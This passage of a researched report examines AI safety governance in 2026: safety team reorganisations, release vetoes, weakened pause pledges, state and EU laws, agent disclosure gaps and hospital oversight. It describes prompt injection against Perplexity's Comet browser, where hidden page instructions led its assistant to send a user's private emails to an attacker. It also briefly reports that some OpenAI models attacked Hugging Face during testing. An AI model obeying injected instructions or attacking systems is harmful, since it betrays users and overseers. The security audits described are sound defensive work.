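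Nobody appears to have lost their job in the change, so it may not have affected headcount. It did make the Future of Life Institute's new index out of date within weeks of publication. OpenAI's answer in the index names Heidecke as one of two safety leaders and lists Preparedness first among its teams. Seven months before the dispute, Fortune (2025) had reported that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year, plus shares, for a new head of preparedness.

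Safety staff have left other companies too. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in about a week. It linked the departures of safety staff to ethical concerns but noted that individual reasons varied.

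Departures are weak evidence of how well a company handles safety. People may leave in protest, for a better offer or because their managers want them gone, and the ones who write public letters get the most attention. OpenAI was also losing commercial executives in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists its chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among those who left as the company prepared to go public. Some of the safety leaders' departures may have been part of that wider turnover. But four safety or ethics leaders left OpenAI within about two months, and their successors had to take over while the company was testing unusually capable models.

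### The argument for integration

OpenAI says it moved safety closer to research because it now develops models faster. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo quoted by WIRED that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often.

There is a good case for this, because a separate safety team may first see a model when it is nearly finished, when any serious objection means a costly delay. Staff who work alongside the model's developers can notice a problem during training and change the training. Similarly, a safety specialist on a product team can influence a feature while engineers are still designing it. OpenAI said in August that it was applying its main alignment techniques (meant to make a model behave as intended) at more stages of training, which would be hard to do from a separate department.

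The main drawback is a conflict of interest, because a manager responsible for both research and safety has to weigh safety delays against their own research schedule. Splitting the work by subject can also leave gaps between subjects. Constantin argues that no team at OpenAI now has an overall view. If a model is moderately good at both hacking and improving itself, someone who saw both results might be more worried than a specialist who saw only one.

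One early test of the new structure went fairly well. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's testers found the danger within weeks of the reorganisation, and the company announced it the next day. But Astra's hacking skills may have been so strong that testers would have found them under any structure.

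### Who can stop a release

A safety team of three people with a veto would have more power over a release than a team of 200 advisers, who could only object to it. OpenAI's most important advisers on catastrophic risk form its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI set up the group in an early version of its framework, which required the Preparedness team to report to it regularly on the latest evidence about risks.

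OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns its Safety Advisory Group to review test results and safeguards before each release the policy covers. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair.

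OpenAI's board provides a check on the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024 OpenAI turned the board's Safety and Security Committee into an oversight body with authority to delay releases over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science, chairs it. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand reports and the board can reverse a decision. The value of these formal powers depends on the committee learning of a problem in time. The board could withdraw a chatbot after release, but not a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

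The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. It says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. It found no procedure at xAI linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model.

The case for leaving the final decision to a chief executive is that someone has to weigh safety against other considerations and take responsibility for the result, and that advisers with a veto might block a useful model over a remote risk. Many people would probably find this more convincing if they trusted the person deciding, but few Americans trust AI companies with such decisions.

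OpenAI showed in August 2026 that it can stop work at considerable cost. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after some of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing and after the finding about Astra. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in its announcement only that "we" slowed down, so it is unclear whether safety staff could have forced a pause that the chief executive opposed.

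According to the same announcement, OpenAI's monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They therefore do not have to prove danger first, as they might if they had to persuade an executive. The rule applies to work inside the company, such as training and testing, and does not give those teams a veto over a release.

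## Company promises and legal duties compared with conduct

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. By the end of 2024, their public documents showed that they had carried out only about half of what they had promised. Since then, four leading developers have weakened their own promises to pause at danger thresholds. California and the European Union now legally require some of the industry's safety practices, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

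### The White House commitments

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three other companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more, including Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their most powerful new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and publish safety reports.

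The commitments did not specify what a company had to do to keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. For example, a company scored a point for "external red-teaming" only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that outsiders had tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of its models. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

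The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking or labelling AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
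| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Companies whose models produce no sound or images automatically got full marks for watermarking, because they had nothing to label. The eight companies whose models produce sound or images averaged 84%, which would still be the best result in the table.

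Wang and colleagues give two averages for protecting model weights, which differ only because Palantir scores zero in their text and full marks in their table. Protecting weights is the weakest area by either average, but it is also where companies have the best reason to say little, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief.

Most of the low scores reflect missing evidence, not necessarily broken promises, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof. The exception is public reporting, which they had promised. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety test results for their main model. The other 11 had not kept the promise to report publicly, unless they had released no new model powerful enough for the commitments to cover.

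Some points were easy to earn. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from seeing some abuse. But only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not earn it in the year it dissolved the team it had promised 20% of its computing power.

These scores are almost two years old, and some would be different today. For instance, Meta scored zero for rewarding people who report unsafe model behaviour, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Meta's reward scheme now covers catastrophic risks.

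Companies have been less reliable about publishing safety reports. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes a complaint that Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late. Google apparently published a longer version only in late June, months after the model's release. The complaint concerned the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The lawmakers asked Google to define "deployment". The definition matters because Google had called the first public version of the model experimental. Fortune also reports that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one.

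### Promises to pause

Several developers had promised in their safety frameworks to stop work or hold back a model if their safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally.

| Company | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | 2026: "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
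| OpenAI | 2023: no release of a model above "medium risk" | 2025: possible release even at "critical risk" if a rival has released a similar model |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards are not ready | 2026: release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model if its critical risk cannot be reduced | 2026: senior officers may ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve release |

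Anthropic made the clearest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines ASL-3 as a set of protections against misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Anthropic pledged that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause training until that security was in place. The company introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so the pledge would have mattered most at the next level, ASL-4, which it had left largely undefined.

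Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps a firm promise to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. In a close race against at least one careless rival, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This may well be the most likely situation, and the one in which competition would most discourage caution.

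Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change in February:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which ruled out a strong claim of safety but did not prove danger. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- The American government had moved slowly on safety and was giving priority to competitiveness.
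- One company might be unable to provide the strongest protections alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also added some duties. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in certain circumstances outside experts must review the report and publish their comments. The Future of Life Institute also welcomed the addition of an annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures, but Anthropic had already promised that check, in almost the same words, in 2025.

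Critics disagree about how serious the change was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, includes an admission that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One participant wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

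The written policy was less binding than those employees suggested. The board could always change it, and a footnote in the 2025 version already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic rewrote the rule before ASL-4 could force a pause, so the change lowers the standard by which people can judge Anthropic's later conduct and is not a performance gap of the kind Porter described. Anyone who relied on what the employees said still has good reason to feel misled.

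OpenAI's change is harder to assess because the old limit of "medium risk" applied to the risk left after safeguards, while "High" now describes what a model can do. Fortune (2025) contrasts the old limit with OpenAI's new willingness to release "high risk" models once it has taken appropriate precautions, but a highly capable model with strong safeguards might have passed under both versions. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety will depend more on real-world safeguards as models become more capable.

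The clause about rivals lets OpenAI relax its safeguards, but only if this does not increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that a second dangerous model adds little risk once people can already use the first. That makes sense if the two models are nearly identical, but OpenAI itself decides how similar they are.

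OpenAI has also kept its rule that development must halt at "Critical", the highest danger level in its framework, although *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough at that level. OpenAI paused some training over its Astra model in August 2026, but it was also rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A revision was reasonable because most of the document dated from 2023, but OpenAI was changing the rule just as it began to matter.

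Google's earlier pledge allowed the company to take other precautions instead of stopping. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the company's researchers argue that security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them. Meta could make a similar argument, because its 2026 framework allows it to reconsider its safeguards "as frontier risks and industry practices evolve".

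### Whether pausing alone helps less careful rivals

All these changes make a company's caution depend partly on what its competitors do. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

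Suppose a careful developer accounts for a tenth of the total risk from AI. If it pauses, the total falls by a tenth at most, and could rise if the developer's customers and researchers move to a less careful rival. The developer would also have less influence on regulation and no new models of its own for safety research. Anthropic concludes that the companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, although it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

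The main weakness of the argument is that every company can use it at once, so each can wait for the others and none pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause. The argument also leaves out what a costly pause might achieve. Anthropic originally hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, and politicians might take a warning more seriously from a company that had stopped work than from one that had only published a report.

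The strength of the competitive argument against pausing also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that stops for a year may lose its place among the leading developers, but OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks without any agreement with its rivals. Competition is therefore a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause unless rivals do the same, but a much weaker reason to give up a short, fixed pause in which outsiders could examine a worrying result.

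Anthropic and OpenAI said in 2026 that they supported having the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals require several well-resourced companies, including some in the United States and China, to stop together under verifiable terms. None of the companies has said exactly what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

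### What the law requires

At the end of 2026, California and the European Union have rules in force for developers of the most powerful models. The dates and penalties for the American laws below come mainly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | In effect |
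|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments with new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents to regulators, secure the model | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
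| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an independent audit each year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The main duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a developer with billions in revenue. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

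Under the California law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A company that breaks its own rules can therefore also break the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The company writes those rules and can change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

Anthropic covers its legal duties and its other promises in separate documents. It meets the requirements of California's SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, and its promises to delay development are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. California could probably punish a breach of the framework more easily than a breach of the policy.

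The three state laws also define catastrophe more broadly than some companies do. They cover a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The European rules are more detailed about how a developer should make decisions. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to set measurable limits on risk and to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. They also agree to have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

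### The White House Accord

The newest American promises are again voluntary. President Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

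These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because each has a date and whether a company has an auditor is a yes-or-no question. It is less clear what the auditors will examine. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors. An auditor could check security procedures without testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

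The internal teams may make little difference at companies that already have several such teams. They could matter more at SpaceX, given the Future of Life Institute's doubts about xAI's safety team.

Five of the six companies also signed the 2023 commitments, and they averaged 71% in the study by Wang and colleagues. That is well above the average for all 16 signatories, but public evidence was still missing for more than a quarter of the indicators on average. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report publicly on how they have kept such commitments. If the companies name their auditors and publish the findings, the public will be able to judge the Accord much better than it could judge the earlier promises.

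### How the rules compare with public demands

Most Americans want companies to publish safety results, have outsiders review powerful models before release, and let the government block dangerous ones. The law now meets part of the first demand, but much less of the other two.

| Demand | What companies must do or have promised | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | Large developers must publish summaries in California | Full results, and equivalent duties for smaller developers |
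| Outside review before release | Signatories of the EU code accept it, with exceptions | A duty in American law |
| Power to block a release | The EU can restrict or withdraw a model already on sale | A general American power to stop a release on safety grounds |

A summary may satisfy many of the people who asked for disclosure, but it doesn't give outside experts enough detail to check the company's conclusions. In California, a company that published no summary would now create a performance gap. If it published a vague one, people might reasonably want more than the law requires, which would be part of the standards gap.

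The Illinois audits will not fully meet the demand for outside review. If a developer's framework calls for weak tests, the company could pass the audit by running them as described. The Americans who told Gallup they wanted independent experts to run safety tests were asking for something closer to the EU code, under which evaluators examine the model itself.

None of the three state laws requires government approval before a model is released, and the export controls used against Anthropic's Fable 5 are not a general substitute for such a requirement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had a more direct power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but not every new model needs permission. Britain has no comparable law, although a large majority there wanted such a power.

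American law could realistically meet more of these demands. Leading developers already publish test results and let outsiders test their models, and requiring all large developers to do the same would close part of the standards gap at a cost that several companies already bear. A power to block releases would be harder to design, because officials would need to judge uncertain test results quickly and could mistakenly keep a useful model off the market.

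The new state laws also focus on catastrophes. If a chatbot gives one tenant wrong legal advice, the harm is far below the laws' threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A firm that sells a chatbot built on another company's model usually has no duties under these laws.

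## AI agents and models released with little published safety evidence

Of 30 prominent AI agents on the market at the end of 2025, only four had their own system card, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No company that relied on another developer's model had published one for its agent. Safety evidence is even scarcer for the millions of models that anyone can download from public repositories, many of which are altered copies of models that someone else tested.

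Some of these companies may have run tests without publishing them. Outsiders tested at least one agent before its launch, and the public learned of this ten months after the test.

### How the AI Agent Index works

Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, recorded what the public could find out about widely used agents. They compiled 95 candidates with AI search tools, compared the list with other catalogues and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. A candidate had to meet three conditions:

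- **Agency:** it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, act outside the conversation and handle varied tasks. In practice, it had to manage at least three uses of tools on its own.
- **Impact:** it had at least 10,000 online searches (or 20,000 "stars" from programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub), or its developer was worth at least $1 billion or already prominent in AI safety indexes or agreements.
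- **Practicality:** members of the public could use it for general tasks without programming skills.

Thirty agents qualified. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five operated a browser, phone or computer, and 13 were platforms that businesses use to automate their work. The conditions for inclusion favour large companies and exclude specialised products, such as the hypothetical assistant for housing law.

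The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all. Seven researchers divided the work by subject, so one person judged, for example, the safety tests of every agent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 with discrepancies. They used only public sources and did not test the agents. The entries describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so some are probably out of date.

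| Published information about the agent | Found | None found |
|---|---|---|
| System card for the agent itself | 4 | 26 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 | 25 |
| Any information on third-party testing | 7 | 23 |
| Scores on tests of ability | 9 | 21 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 | 12 |

Eight of the 45 pieces of information concerned safety, including limits on what the agent can do, tests by the company or outsiders, and known incidents. Of the 240 safety entries for the 30 agents, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%). Leaving out the entries for known incidents, which may be empty because nothing has gone wrong, would lower the 56% by only about two points.

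Business platforms had the highest share of empty safety entries (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat assistants (44%). The order of the first two is not reliable. In February 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported 64% for browser agents and 63% for business platforms, and the researchers have revised some entries since.

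Companies that sell to businesses often publish certificates or statements of compliance with standards such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. Most of the 30 agents came with such documents. A company can meet SOC 2 without testing whether its agent might delete the wrong files or email the wrong person.

### What a buyer of Comet could learn

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can click, type and read pages, including pages where the user is logged in. Its main known weakness is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Staufer and colleagues chose Comet as one of their three case studies. A careful buyer at the end of 2025 could have found the following:

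| Buyer's question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| How much does it do without asking? | Almost everything, once it has started a task |
| Can a hostile web page take control of it? | Yes, outside researchers had shown several ways |
| What has Perplexity done about this? | It had published research on defences |
| How did Comet itself perform in safety tests? | No results found |
| Did outsiders test it before launch? | No information found |
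| What keeps a mistake from spreading? | Nothing found beyond the defences against prompt injection |

The buyer knew not to give Comet access to a bank account but lacked the information to compare its safety with that of another browser agent.

One of the answers changed on 20 February 2026, the day of the Cambridge announcement. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, a security firm, to test its Comet browser before launch. In an April 2025 audit, the firm's testers got the browser's assistant to send a user's private emails to an attacker. Perplexity's head of security says the company closed these gaps before launch.

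The audit was good practice, but it would not have answered all the buyer's questions. It covered the theft of private data through hostile pages, but not, for example, whether Comet might book the wrong flight. The problem it covered also persisted. A month after Comet's debut, Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that the assistant still did not distinguish a user's instructions from the text of a web page, according to Tom's Hardware. Knowing about the audit would have helped early users watch for this kind of failure.

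### Why testing the model is not enough

A model may occasionally follow instructions hidden in a text it is summarising. In a chat window without tools, the user gets a misleading summary. In a browser with access to the user's email, the same model can send private messages to a stranger. Its developer may have measured exactly how often it makes this mistake, but the harm depends on what the product allows it to do.

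A company that builds a product on a model also gives the model standing instructions. A firm might tell its housing assistant always to give a definite answer, and a model that usually admits uncertainty may then stop doing so. If the product has a memory, an error in one conversation can affect later ones. The model's developer can't test every such setup because it doesn't know what other companies will build. Staufer and colleagues therefore argue that a valid test of an agent has to include its actual tools and degree of independence.

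Tests of a model still provide some evidence about the safety of an agent built on it. If a model lacks the knowledge to help someone make a biological weapon, an ordinary scheduling agent built on it probably won't help either. Outside China, almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers test them for such dangers. The Index leaves those tests out because it deliberately records only evidence about the agents. A buyer can still use the tests to judge the model's knowledge, but they are much less useful for predicting how the agent might act.

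Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies contribute to one agent. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer service software, lets businesses create their own agents with its Breeze platform. OpenAI supplies the models, and the customer chooses the agent's task and which actions need approval. HubSpot can't foresee everything customers will use their agents for, and those customers have no way to examine the model. HubSpot mentions a security test by an outside firm but gives no results. Even if nobody has tested the finished agent, OpenAI can cite its system card, HubSpot its certificates, and the customer both.

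*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people who build software on existing models and a survey of another 86. Half of the interviewees relied on the companies that supplied their models, data or services to have taken precautions. One said that many people choose Meta and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute later gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment.

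Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested for failures themselves, although some only tried a few questions chosen at random. But only five described studying information about a model's risks, and three examined the data behind it. They therefore did most of their checking after choosing a model, when switching would cost more. Survey respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their two biggest difficulties, so some may have skipped the documents because they expected to learn little.

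The study is too small to show how common such reliance is. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 people through the model repository Hugging Face, of whom 13 took part, and found five more through their own contacts. They discarded two of the 18 interviews, leaving 16. Even if those 16 people had been a random sample, a result of one half would be compatible with a true share from about a quarter to three quarters.

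### Models that anyone can download

Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of AI models, about 2.9 million in 2026. People can download most of them, change them by fine-tuning and publish the result under a new name. The original developer usually has no practical way to monitor or recall these copies.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model gave more harmful answers after training on harmless instructions. In another experiment, training on school mathematics problems weakened a Llama 2 model's safeguards. These models are old, and newer ones may keep their safeguards better, but only testing the fine-tuned version would show whether they do.

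Researchers who looked for safety information in Hugging Face model cards got very different results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models for safety-related words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 cards for models of many types and sizes. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to extract information on every model with more than 100 downloads.

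| Study | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 | Words related to safety | 75% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 | A mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 | A safety-risk assessment that the tool could extract | 10% |

None of these percentages measures the share of models with published safety test results. The 75% is too high because a card could qualify with a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content". Many of the mentions behind the 65% were also superficial. The 10% is too low because the tool evidently missed a lot. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although such statements recur in the cards that *AI Transparency Atlas* covers. The true share is probably well below 75% even for the most popular models, but we can't calculate it from these studies.

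Models with less documentation usually have less safety information too. The tool found a safety assessment for only 1.3% of 18,667 models for which it found no licence, training dataset or research paper. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of nearly two million models, reports that a third had no model card. Half of the existing cards had about 240 words or fewer.

Most of these models have hardly any users, since only about 3% of those on Hugging Face had more than 100 downloads. But even among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the amount of safety-related language in its model card. The amount varied more by developer, with Meta and Google using more of this language than Alibaba did for its Qwen models.

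There is less published safety evidence for modified versions of models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) checked 388 model cards for modified versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. A keyword search had selected these cards, so they were probably better than average. An AI system judged whether each card described the model's task, training method, training data and any safety aims or measures. At most 26 cards (7%) covered all four. Others may have mentioned safety without covering the other three topics, but stating a safety aim is much easier than running a test.

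### From "none found" to "none done"

In the Index, "None found" means that the researchers found no public information, and "None" means that they confirmed something did not exist. The distinction mattered for Comet's third-party testing, where "None found" was correct at the end of 2025 but "None" would have been false.

The published results alone establish that at least five of the 30 agents had undergone safety tests by their own companies and at least four by third parties, though all 30 may have had both kinds of test. Staufer and colleagues confirmed third-party tests for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, and the fourth agent is Comet. For the other agents with some information on third-party testing, the evidence was apparently weaker. HubSpot, for example, mentioned a security test but gave no results.

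The companies could have narrowed these ranges by correcting their entries. The researchers gave them four weeks to do so, but only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. They used these comments to revise the Index but kept the correspondence confidential, so readers can't tell whether any company admitted that it had not tested its agent.

Interviews with model developers suggest that it is common both to skip evaluations and to leave results unpublished. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits. They studied social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use, not dangerous abilities. One interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly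 affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". When none of these conditions applies, a missing result may well mean that the developer never ran the evaluation.

Other answers suggest that companies withhold some results. One interviewee said companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. Another said that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate sensitive content, such as hate speech, very intensively. Yet Reuel and colleagues gave each of the two companies' release reports an average of only about 1.3 on that subject, on a scale from 0 to 3 for detail. If the second interviewee was right, these companies do more of this testing than they publish.

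A company with reassuring test results has a commercial reason to publish them, so silence is some evidence that the results were poor or that the company ran no tests. Silence is weaker evidence in security, where publishing a flaw before fixing it can help attackers. At launch, Perplexity published nothing about its audit, although it could have announced the audit without giving details.

A product with no published safety results may still have been tested, and how likely that is depends partly on who released it. Someone who uploads a modified model with a blank model card has probably not run a safety test, because tests take time and the uploader may have no customers to satisfy. A large company such as SAP or Microsoft very likely tests its agents in some way, but its tests may cover data security and reliability more than harmful actions.

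At the end of 2025, 25 of the 30 agents did not meet the public demand for published test results, even if their makers had tested them privately. Most of this shortfall is part of the standards gap, because few rules require the makers of such products to publish safety results. According to Chae and colleagues, the duties to disclose safety risks mainly cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California. Fine-tuning a small model at home takes far fewer operations than either threshold.

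## Oversight in the organisations that use AI

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of it, but about four in ten do not say they monitor most of it after installing it. In a 2025 Australian survey, a third of organisations had robust processes for monitoring their AI. In New York City, which requires employers to publish audits of certain hiring tools, investigators found audits at 18 of 391 employers. Little of this research shows whether the unchecked systems are the ones that could do serious harm.

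The hospitals and employers here deploy AI systems. People seem to care about oversight of AI in use at least as much as about outside testing. In KPMG's survey, monitoring and human override both ranked above independent assurance as reasons to trust an AI system.

An organisation can check a whole system, for example by comparing a year of its predictions with what later happened, or it can have someone look at individual outputs. Surveys mostly count checks of whole systems, while the common assurance that "a human reviews it" refers to individual outputs.

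### Hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models to estimate which patients are likely to develop sepsis, fall or miss an appointment. A model may do worse in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data, so the hospital needs to test it on its own records.

A 2025 study in *Health Affairs* found that about 65% of US hospitals used such models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. MedTech Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated the models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. The data came from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey.

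The university's summary of the second result, that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated bias, is probably too harsh. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same survey and the next one for the US government. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, with answers ranging from "all" to "none". In 2023, 44% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% said some or a few. The *Health Affairs* figure very likely leaves out that 29%.

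| Check, using the hospital's own data | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after installation | not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The percentages for 2024 are shares of the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI. Only 3% to 5% said they had evaluated none of their models. Many more didn't know, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. At those hospitals, a clinical committee may have evaluated the models without telling that person, or nobody may have evaluated them.

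These are hospitals' own accounts, and "evaluated for accuracy" could describe a careful study or a quick comparison. In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and region, but this wouldn't correct the results if careless hospitals were less willing to answer.

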